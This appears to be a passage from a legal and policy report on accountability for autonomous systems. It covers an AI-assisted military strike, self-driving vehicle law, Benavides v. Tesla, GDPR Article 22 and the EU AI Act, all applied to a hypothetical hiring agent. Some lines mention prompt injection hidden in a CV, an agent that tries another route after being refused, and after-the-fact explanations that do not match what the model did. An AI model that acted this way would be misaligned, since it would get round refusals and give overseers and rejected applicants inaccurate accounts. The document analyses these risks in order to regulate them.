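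American forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to Air Force Times, the system combines satellite images, drone feeds, radar and intercepted signals, classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages. With its help, the forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude model ran inside Maven. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, notes that the Pentagon made Maven a formal long-term programme only in March. An Article 36 review could not have waited for that step, because a state must review a means of warfare before its forces use it.

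Press accounts agree on much of what went wrong with the data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian naval base. Analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) shows that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015. The Decoder reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Several reviews of the site followed, but nobody corrected the database entry.

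Reports on the Minab school strike disagree about the software's role. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which officials familiar with the inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also lists cuts to staff who work on preventing civilian harm. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, and the article adds that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as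 a target. Without the inquiry's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven proposed the school, passed on an old entry or played no part.

In the strongest official finding so far, a UN fact-finding mission said in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report*, on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, that the mission rejected the idea of an accidental hit during an attack on the neighbouring military site and concluded that the US had aimed at the school building. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. In March the White House had said that the United States does not target civilians (Michigan Public, 2026). The finding leaves open whether the people who chose the target knew the building was a school.

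A weapons review might have exposed the weakness at Minab, but only if it had covered the data as well as the software. A test of how well Maven recognises naval buildings in recent images would have missed an outdated database entry. Working from old records is part of a targeting system's expected use, so reviewers could have required a recent image before every strike.

### Who answers for a strike

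Responsibility falls first on the state. A state is responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces under Article 91 of Protocol I and under the Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States. It is responsible to the victims' state whether the mistake began in a database, a model or an officer's judgment. The state also chose the software, the staffing and the pace. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. Officials called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake".

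Individual guilt requires more. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable for subordinates' war crimes if he or she knew, or had reason to know, of them and failed to act. The doctrine fits software badly because a program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. A commander's liability for a targeting program therefore depends on his or her own decisions, such as using it for that task at that speed, or attacking without doing everything feasible to verify the target. The weapons review matters here too, because a commander has little excuse for ignoring a written condition but can say that nobody gave a warning if the lawyers attached no conditions.

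The responsibility of a person who approves a strike depends largely on what information they had and how long they had to review it. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind a target. Someone who has a minute to read an outdated file may make a terrible mistake without committing a crime, because a crime requires at least some awareness of the risk. In that case, the people who supplied the file and set the pace are better placed to prevent the next mistake. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine decides.

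## Vehicles: who is driving, and under what conditions

An officer who approves a machine's target after a minute's look remains at least partly responsible for the strike. Road traffic law treats a driver who relies on driver assistance in much the same way, but in some countries it also sets a point where the person in the driving seat stops being responsible for the driving. Engineers use the SAE levels to describe the steps towards that point, but legislatures decide where it lies and who becomes responsible once a car has passed it.

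### The SAE levels

J3016, the SAE International standard that defines the levels of driving automation, starts from the job a driver does, which it calls the "dynamic driving task". According to iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the ISO edition of the same text, this task covers steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, reacting to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The levels describe how a feature and a person divide the task, and who responds when something fails (the "fallback").

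| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Feature does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2: partial | Feature does both | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3: conditional | System | System | Person, on request | Limited conditions |
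| 4: high | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5: full | System | System | System | No set limits |

For the person in the car, the largest change comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the car may steer and keep its distance for an hour, but the driver supervises throughout. The driver also decides when it is appropriate to switch the feature on, according to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. At Level 3 the system monitors the road, and the person only has to be ready to respond when the system prompts them or when something obvious happens, such as a burst tyre. After the prompt, the system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds.

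At Level 4 the system must also be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, without help. In the standard's example, a driverless car in a city centre develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, parks at the roadside and calls for assistance. A feature that can do this in only some of the situations it was designed for remains at Level 3.

The limited conditions in the table are the feature's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, times of day and traffic in which its maker designed it to work. A level means little without this domain. A shuttle that drives itself around a closed campus is at Level 4, while a motorway assistant that works on far more roads is at Level 2 because a driver has to watch it. The levels therefore measure how much of the job the person has handed over rather than how capable the machine is. For trips on which a car may ask the person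 to drive, Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes those where the person must take over to keep the trip safe from those where they need to do so only if they want to reach the destination.

J3016 is a voluntary standard, not a liability rule, but its levels are also used outside engineering. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found that users consider the levels when buying a car, and that manufacturers and policymakers use them to communicate. They also found that the scheme does not cover everything these groups need, although they think a clearly better one would be hard to devise.

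### What the British Act adds to the levels

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use the levels. Its self-driving test requires the equipment to control the vehicle with nobody monitoring, so the London law firm Slaughter and May concludes that "hands off, eyes on" steering should fail. A Level 2 feature should therefore fail however well it drives, because it is designed to have a driver watching.

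The vehicle must also be able to travel "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The government must assess safety against a published statement of principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

The Act turns the operational design domain into a legal boundary. The assessment depends on location and circumstances, so one vehicle can pass on a motorway and fail in a town. Each authorisation must specify the feature, how to engage it, where and in what circumstances it passes the test, and whether it needs a person in the vehicle who can take over. If a vehicle has several authorised features, it must be possible to tell which one is on at any moment.

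The authorised self-driving entity responsible for the vehicle must be of good repute and good financial standing, and is listed in a public register. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the entity's agreement if the vehicle commits a single traffic infraction.

The Act's transition demand is the legal version of Level 3's request for help. Where the authorisation requires one, the rules must aim to ensure that:

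- any lawful user can perceive the demand, including users with disabilities;
- the user has enough time to prepare and take control;
- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime;
- the car gives a further alert when the time runs out;
- the car deals safely with a user who never responds.

The user-in-charge's immunity follows this sequence. It ends when the time to take over runs out, unless the offence happens because the car does not deal safely with the user's failure to respond. If the user takes the wheel and a collision results from something the car had already done, the user is still immune as long as they drove as a careful and competent driver would. That rule removes a reason to let the car crash instead of intervening. A user also loses the immunity by deliberately interfering with the equipment so that the feature runs outside its authorised area, or by walking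 away from a badly parked car.

The UK Parliament granted immunity to a person who, while the feature is on, is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. A nervous user who watches the road the whole way therefore keeps the immunity. The user still counts as the driver for all other purposes, so the immunity does not cover, for example, driving without a licence or while unfit.

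A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person, who does not have to prove fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. This helps victims because the dispute about software takes place later, between companies. A policy may exclude the insured person's own losses if they altered the software in a way the policy forbids, or failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical.

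### What is in force in Britain

The 2018 Act is already in force, as Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) confirms, but the central parts of the 2024 Act are not. In June 2026 the official text still marked the whole authorisation scheme as prospective. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until the statement of safety principles has taken effect, so no driver can yet claim the new immunity.

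Smaller parts of the Automated Vehicles Act have come into force first. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*, since 1 January 2026 the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered its self-driving software, and the offence of fitting unsuitable parts has covered installing software. Digital Policy Alert also records that most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports that regulations restricting how companies may market automated vehicles take effect on 7 January 2027. The government plans to implement the whole Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*.

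### Germany and the international rules

Germany has had similar rules for longer and gives less weight to the handover. Since 2017, its Road Traffic Act has let drivers turn their attention away from the road while a highly or fully automated feature is on. They must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car prompts them to, or when it is obvious that the feature can no longer handle the conditions.

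In 2021 Germany also allowed vehicles that need no driver, but only in a "defined operating area" that the competent authority has approved. A person called the technical supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres that it proposes when it cannot continue alone. The supervisor does not have to watch the whole journey. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

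In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, remains strictly liable for accidents, whether a person or the system was driving. German victims therefore have less need for a new rule like Britain's on insurers. The definition of autonomy mainly determines the duties of the keeper, the supervisor and the manufacturer, and has little effect on who pays first.

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, a vehicle is deemed to meet that requirement while it uses an automated driving system that complies with the technical rules and with national law on its operation. This applies only within the country whose rules the system meets. The article leaves each country to decide whether the system counts as the driver and who is liable.

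UN Regulation No. 157 sets technical rules for one Level 3 feature, automated lane keeping. The feature may run only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation first capped its speed at 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h. The car must check that the driver is available, for instance by detecting movement, and must ask the driver to take over before conditions go beyond those the feature is designed for. If the driver does not react, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after asking. By early 2026 the same UN forum had drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems in general, under which manufacturers would have to make a documented case that their system is safe.

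### Benavides v. Tesla

When a system falls below the legal threshold for self-driving, the driver remains responsible, but others may be responsible too. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured.

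The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that both sides accepted that Autopilot was a Level 2 system. The driver, McGee, admitted that it was his job to drive safely and react to stop signs. The parties also agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. Because a Level 2 system leaves the driver responsible for driving, these points might have settled the case.

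The judge let the case go to a jury because Florida law allows an accident to have more than one cause, and because the plaintiffs had evidence about the design. Tesla's manual limited Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers use it on two-lane country roads like this one. Tesla answered that at Level 2 the driver decides when the feature is appropriate. That is a correct reading of J3016, but it does not show that a car allowing such use is reasonably safe.

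The car had also recorded 23 "strikeouts" in three months, each time shutting Autopilot off because McGee was not paying attention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. On his final drive he was one warning away from another strikeout. Tesla had the data but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

The criticism that Tesla failed to act on the strikeouts is stronger than the criticism that it allowed Autopilot on that road. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator, and other drivers run the same stop sign without Autopilot. But one expert thought that a remedy Tesla introduced later, in a recall, would "probably" have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day. Federal safety regulators had separately found that Autopilot's controls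 did not do enough to keep drivers attentive and that its name was misleading.

In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Carrier Management, 2026).

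Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is listed as pending (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The Chamber, which supports Tesla, argues that the verdict would require carmakers to add features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cap the punitive award at three times the net compensation, which would be about $129 million if "net" means Tesla's own share. Such a cap would not change the finding of 33 percent fault.

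A jury verdict under one state's law binds no other court, and the appeal may still change it. Even so, the case shows that a definition of self-driving mainly determines the driver's legal position. A manufacturer cannot use the "driver assistance" label as a complete defence if it knows that people rely on the feature to do more than assist them.

### The hiring agent judged by road rules

Researchers have also proposed levels of autonomy for software agents, but the vehicle scheme depends on more than levels. It would suit the hiring agent only if the agent had a bounded domain, one continuous task, a signal for a person to take over, and an approved body responsible for it.

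The developer can set much of the domain through permissions, such as limiting the agent to night-shift posts in one country, certain job sites and a budget of 2,000 euros. Permissions control what the agent can access, but they do not identify the kind of case it is handling. A car can check whether it is on a motorway, whereas an application from somebody who mentions a disability, or whose foreign qualification has no obvious equivalent, arrives through the same tool as the other 199. The developer could write rules that send such cases to a person, but the agent would have to recognise them first.

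Driving is one continuous task with a steady aim, while the agent has several tasks. The British approach of authorising each feature separately would help, and a log of tool calls would show which function was in use. But the developer cannot easily make the functions independent, since a badly worded advert changes who applies and therefore who is rejected.

A takeover signal is the easiest part to build, because a tool that requires approval already provides one, and an agent can usually wait hours for a person to respond, while a car has only seconds. Pausing is also a fairly good minimal risk condition for recruitment, at least before any rejections have gone out. Stopping a car usually ends the danger, but pausing an agent does not take back 180 emails it has already sent.

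Unlike a driver, who can look up and see the road, a manager who opens an approval request sees only what the agent put in it. Applying the British requirement that a user have enough time to prepare to take over would therefore mean giving the manager access to the applications themselves. A rule is also needed for when the manager doesn't answer. If no answer means refusal, the refusal has to cover every tool that leads to the same result, because a refused agent typically tries another way.

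Benavides bears on the vendor's role in this arrangement. If the vendor tells customers in its instructions to review every rejection, but its software lets them switch the review off and its records show that most do, its position would be close to Tesla's. The vendor could limit the agent to its stated use, or suspend automatic rejection for a customer who approves hundreds of cases in a few seconds. Whether a court would treat the agent as a product is a separate question.

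Permission settings cannot create the approved body. The British scheme relies on a regulator that tests the vehicle, a register of who is responsible for it, and a power to withdraw the authorisation. An authorisation for a type of vehicle also has to fit every vehicle of that type equally well. The hiring agent differs between customers, because each one chooses its own tools, instructions and limits, and it may change when the vendor replaces the model. A vendor could lock the configuration and ask an authority to approve that version, but recruitment software has no equivalent of the road scheme's authorities, and the booking agent belongs to another firm in any case.

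A regulator would also need to be able to detect the agent's mistakes. Running a red light is visible, and doing it once is enough to put a British authorisation at risk. Unlawful discrimination may show up only as a pattern across the 180 rejections, when no single rejection looks wrong. The vendor could accept responsibility for such a pattern in its contract with the hiring company, but the rejected applicants probably could not enforce that contract.

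## Data protection: decisions made solely by automated means

A rejected applicant probably cannot enforce the vendor's contract, but data protection law gives that person rights against the hiring company. The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process someone's personal data. Article 22 limits which decisions a controller may leave to a machine. The UK, California and Colorado have their own rules, and the four regimes differ mainly in how much a human must contribute to a decision before the restrictions no longer apply.

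### What Article 22 requires

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from "a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Profiling means automatically evaluating a person from personal data, for instance by predicting how well they would do a job. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, no human played a real part in it, and its effect is serious. If any of these conditions is not met, the rest of the GDPR still applies.

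Losing a benefit or having a contract cancelled is a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives automatic refusal of an online loan application and recruitment "without any human intervention" as examples of similarly significant effects. EU data protection authorities set out broader criteria in their 2017 guidelines, and *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish authority, AEPD, repeats them. Rejecting a job applicant easily meets these criteria, which cover decisions that can significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting impact or, in extreme cases, exclude people or discriminate against them.

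The 2017 guidelines count human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A decision can still be automated if a human wrote the rule it applies. For example, the guidelines treat speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as automated decisions, although people set both the speed limit and the fine.

A controller may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, are allowed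 only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the resulting scores to lenders. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked the agency what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

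The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led a lender to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that the score itself was the automated decision because the lender "draws strongly" on it.

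The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation under the rules on automated decisions.

In the same judgment, the Court held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected does not invoke it. The hiring company therefore breaks the rule when its agent unlawfully rejects an applicant, even if the applicant never complains.

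Under the SCHUFA test, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how people use it, so the same score might not count at a lender that often departs from it. A vendor that scores candidates for many employers could be taking the decisions itself if those employers almost always follow the scores. If the vendor in the hiring case only runs the agent on one company's instructions, it would usually be a processor, the GDPR's term for a party that handles data on a controller's behalf, and the decisions would be the hiring company's.

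### Explaining an automated decision

A person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained this phrase in February 2025 in case C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form she can understand. Handing over an algorithm or a detailed account of every step does not meet that standard. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs her right to an explanation against the company's interest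 in secrecy.

This duty is harder to meet with an agent than with a credit score. The AEPD notes that, without strict control of an agent's sources, services and memory, small variations can lead it to take different steps on each run. Running the agent again may therefore not show why it rejected somebody last week. The company needs a log of what the agent read, which criteria it applied and what it did. If the company asks the model to explain the decision afterwards, it may get a plausible explanation that does not match what happened.

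The Court's suggestion about different data has the same problem. Before telling an applicant that another year of experience would have changed the outcome, the company would have to run both the original and the altered application through the agent several times. If the agent accepted the original on some runs, the honest explanation would be that the rejection was partly due to chance, and a person ought to review the application.

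### Human review that is only symbolic

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its systems flagged possible fraud. It said a specialist team of employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and the court concluded that their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

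In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the same court found that fraud probability scores and earnings profiles also involved automated decisions. As in SCHUFA, a step before the final outcome could qualify as an automated decision.

Uber lost its argument about human review because it could not show what its employees had contributed. A company that relies on human review should therefore keep evidence of it, such as which documents the reviewer opened, how long the review took and how often the reviewer changed the result. In the hiring case, the software's log will record the manager's click, but the click alone is not evidence of any of these things.

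### The Spanish guidance on agents

The AEPD's February 2026 guidance on agents states that using an agent may involve automation but "will not always involve automated decisions" in the sense of Article 22. In its example, an agent searches the internet for events, writes summaries and sends them to employees according to their declared interests. Article 22 does not apply, even if the agent does all of this unsupervised, because nothing it does has a serious effect on anyone.

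Autonomy is therefore not enough to trigger Article 22, and it isn't necessary either, since the article would also cover the simple night-shift filter. According to the AEPD, how autonomous an agent is depends on its technical design, the human intervention planned around it and how the organisation implements both. The controller makes these choices.

The controller also remains responsible for the result. Under the guidance, whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing is the controller, even if the means include an agent. One of the threats the guidance lists for agents is that all responsibility gets shifted to the user or to human supervisors, so the hiring company could not avoid its duties by blaming the manager who clicked.

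Other firms may still have duties of their own. To work out each firm's role, the AEPD recommends asking what the relationship would be if people did the work instead of an agent. An outside firm that arranged interviews on the hiring company's behalf would normally be a processor. The vendor of the booking agent is in the same position, so the company must check its contract with the vendor, find out whether the vendor reuses or stores the data, and tell applicants who receives it.

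An automated action can be risky even if Article 22 does not cover it. The guidance gives the example of an agent that may send emails or transfer files and could disclose personal data in doing so. Under the guidance, controllers should make certain actions reversible from the design stage. For example, the hiring company could hold each rejection email for a day to give a person time to stop it.

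The AEPD also describes a security rule, the "rule of 2", which several authors have adapted for agents. An agent should not simultaneously process unchecked input, have access to sensitive information and take actions automatically. The hiring agent does all three, because it reads applications written by strangers, handles personal records, and sends rejections and spends money. An applicant could hide an instruction to the agent in a CV. Under the rule, when an agent processes unchecked input and has access to sensitive information, a human should supervise any action that has an effect inside or outside the organisation. The rule is a stronger reason to supervise the hiring agent's actions than Article 22 alone, because it also covers the advert purchases.

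### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Its version of Article 22 would have stated when a controller may take automated decisions, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) criticised this as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

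The Council, which represents the member states, went back to the older structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the change from an early compromise text. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory Note* (2026), which accompanied a later version in April, confirms that the text keeps the prohibition. The Council of the EU's May draft (2026) again starts from the person's right and keeps the safeguards for decisions that rest on a contract or consent.

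The Council did keep a change that matters to employers. In the May draft, a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) covers decisions that are necessary for a contract. It says that the fact that a human could also take the decision does not prevent the controller from automating it, but that the controller should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions. A hiring company would therefore not fail the necessity test merely because its staff could have read the applications. It would still have to show that automation was necessary, and the recital leaves open what "necessary" means. For recruitment, the answer matters more than whether Article 22 opens with a right or with a permission.

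The member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament has settled its own position. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament tabled to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts of the package. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament had paused its talks because of disagreements within the EPP, its largest group. The existing Article 22 therefore continues to apply.

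### The British, Californian and Colorado wordings

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on solely automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The new rules have applied since February 2026.

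The British definition is close to the one in European case law, but its consequences differ. A controller may now make most of its significant decisions automatically on any ordinary legal ground except the new one for "recognised legitimate interests". It must tell people about the decisions, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. Only decisions that use sensitive data still require explicit consent or a specific legal basis.

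The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, expects a reviewer to weigh the case properly and be able to change the outcome. Like the Spanish guidance, its January 2026 report on agentic AI says that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or integrate.

California's privacy regulations cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. "Substantially replace" sounds broader than "solely", but the regulations define it as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if they:

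- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse it together with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

This is the most precise of the four tests of human involvement, and a company could turn it into a checklist. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, but the regulator dropped that wording. Businesses that use technology covered by the final rules for significant decisions, including hiring, must comply by 1 January 2027. They must notify people beforehand, explain on request how they used the technology and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

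Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people, but the legislature replaced it in May 2026, before its main duties took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, applies from January 2027 to technology that materially influences a consequential decision, such as whether to hire someone, and it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Companies must disclose that they use the technology. After an adverse decision, they must explain the technology's role and give the person an opportunity to correct wrong data and seek human review.

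In the EU, the UK and California, a company can avoid the restrictions by properly involving a human. Human involvement generally doesn't exempt a company in Colorado, so companies there have less reason to add a reviewer just for show. The drawback is that Colorado's rule also covers software that only ranks or recommends, even if users check every result carefully.

### The hiring agent under the four rules

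Suppose the hiring company and its applicants were in each of these places in turn, and the company was large enough for California's law to apply.

| Law | 180 rejections | Shortlist | Adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Covered, and probably unlawful | Covered if the review was a formality | Not covered |
| UK | Covered, but mostly lawful with safeguards | Covered if the review was a formality | Not covered |
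| California | Covered; notice and explanation required | Covered unless the manager analysed the applications | Not covered |
| Colorado | Covered; notice and explanation required | Covered even after a careful review | Not covered |

The rejections are covered everywhere because nobody looked at them and each one denied somebody the chance of a job. The company might reply that a person wrote the instruction, but a person also sets the rule that a speeding camera applies, and the camera's fines still count as solely automated decisions. The company's argument is even weaker than the one for the camera, because the instruction was to fill a post by Friday and the agent worked out the grounds for rejection itself.

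In the EU, the company would then need an exception. Under the 2017 guidelines, automated sifting may be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for a post. One person could read this company's 200 applications in ten hours, at three minutes each. Consent is also doubtful, because an applicant who must accept automated rejection or withdraw has no free choice. Consent would be more convincing if the company offered to have a person read the application instead, with no disadvantage to the applicant. Without such an offer, or a national law that permits the practice, the 180 rejections probably break Article 22.

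The same rejections could be lawful in the UK if the company told the applicants about the automated decision and gave them a real opportunity to have a person review it. But the stricter rule applies if an application reveals sensitive information, such as a disability, and the agent uses that information in its decision. An agent that reads whole CVs will come across such information, so the company would have to remove it first or send those applications to a person.

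In California, the company does not have to offer an opt-out if it uses the technology only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. The company would therefore also lose this exemption if the 180 rejections showed a discriminatory pattern. In Colorado, every rejected applicant could ask for an explanation.

The shortlist harms the 12 applicants who reached the manager but were left off it. If she read the 20 applications, compared them with the agent's proposal and was free to change it, she took the decision, and the EU, British and Californian restrictions would not apply. If she approved the list within a few seconds, the agent effectively took the decision. If she read only the agent's summaries, her review would fail the Californian test, which also requires her to consider other relevant information, and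 would probably fail the European one for the same reason. Colorado's law would apply in all three cases, because the agent's proposal shaped the result.

The 12 also have an argument under SCHUFA. If the manager almost always approves what the agent proposes, the company draws strongly on the agent's list, and the list itself may be the decision. A high rate of agreement is ambiguous, however, since a careful manager would also usually agree with a good agent. SCHUFA also concerned a separate company that held information the lender lacked, whereas here one company controls the whole process. A court should therefore look at how the manager reviewed the list as well as how often she agreed with it. Experiments on whether reviewers change outcomes are also relevant.

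The 2,000 euros of adverts fall outside all four rules because buying advertising space is not a decision about a particular applicant. That could change if the agent used personal data to choose who would see the adverts. Under the 2017 guidelines, targeted advertising usually does not have a significant effect, but it can in some cases, for instance when it exploits someone's vulnerabilities. An older worker who never sees the advert may lose a chance of the job, but would struggle to identify a decision about them. In California, a claim based on the targeting would fail anyway, because the regulations do not count advertising as a significant decision.

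## The EU AI Act: varying levels of autonomy

Under data protection law, the test is whether a human played a real part in a decision about a person. The EU AI Act applies earlier, to the software itself, and puts most of its duties on the company that develops it. The Act's definition of an AI system contains the word "autonomy", but whether the strict rules apply to an agent depends mainly on what the developer intends it to do, and little on how autonomous it is.

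### Autonomy in the definition of an AI system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that pursues explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its input how to generate outputs. These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. Adaptation after deployment is optional, because the definition uses the word "may".

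Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, explains that an AI system has "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) set a very low threshold for autonomy, which excludes only systems designed to work solely with full manual human involvement. A program that needs somebody to type in data still meets the threshold if it then produces an output that nobody controlled or specified exactly. An expert system, which draws conclusions from knowledge that specialists have encoded, meets it by making a recommendation.

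An agent that asks permission before every tool call easily meets the Act's definition of an AI system, because the model itself works out what to request. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a paper on compliance for companies that provide agents, finds that agents satisfy every element of the definition. But the definition does not distinguish one agent from another, because Article 3(1) mentions levels of autonomy without naming any or attaching duties to them. J3016, by contrast, divides the driving task differently at each of its levels.

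The requirement of inference excludes more software than the requirement of autonomy. Recital 12 excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The simple filter that rejects every applicant who cannot work nights would therefore probably fall outside the AI Act, although Article 22 GDPR would cover its rejections. A filter with a hundred interlocking rules is a harder case, because it starts to resemble an expert system. The European Commission gives no cut-off in its guidelines and warns against applying the definition mechanically. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the definition.

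### Intended purpose and the high-risk list

The Act bans a few practices and imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement.

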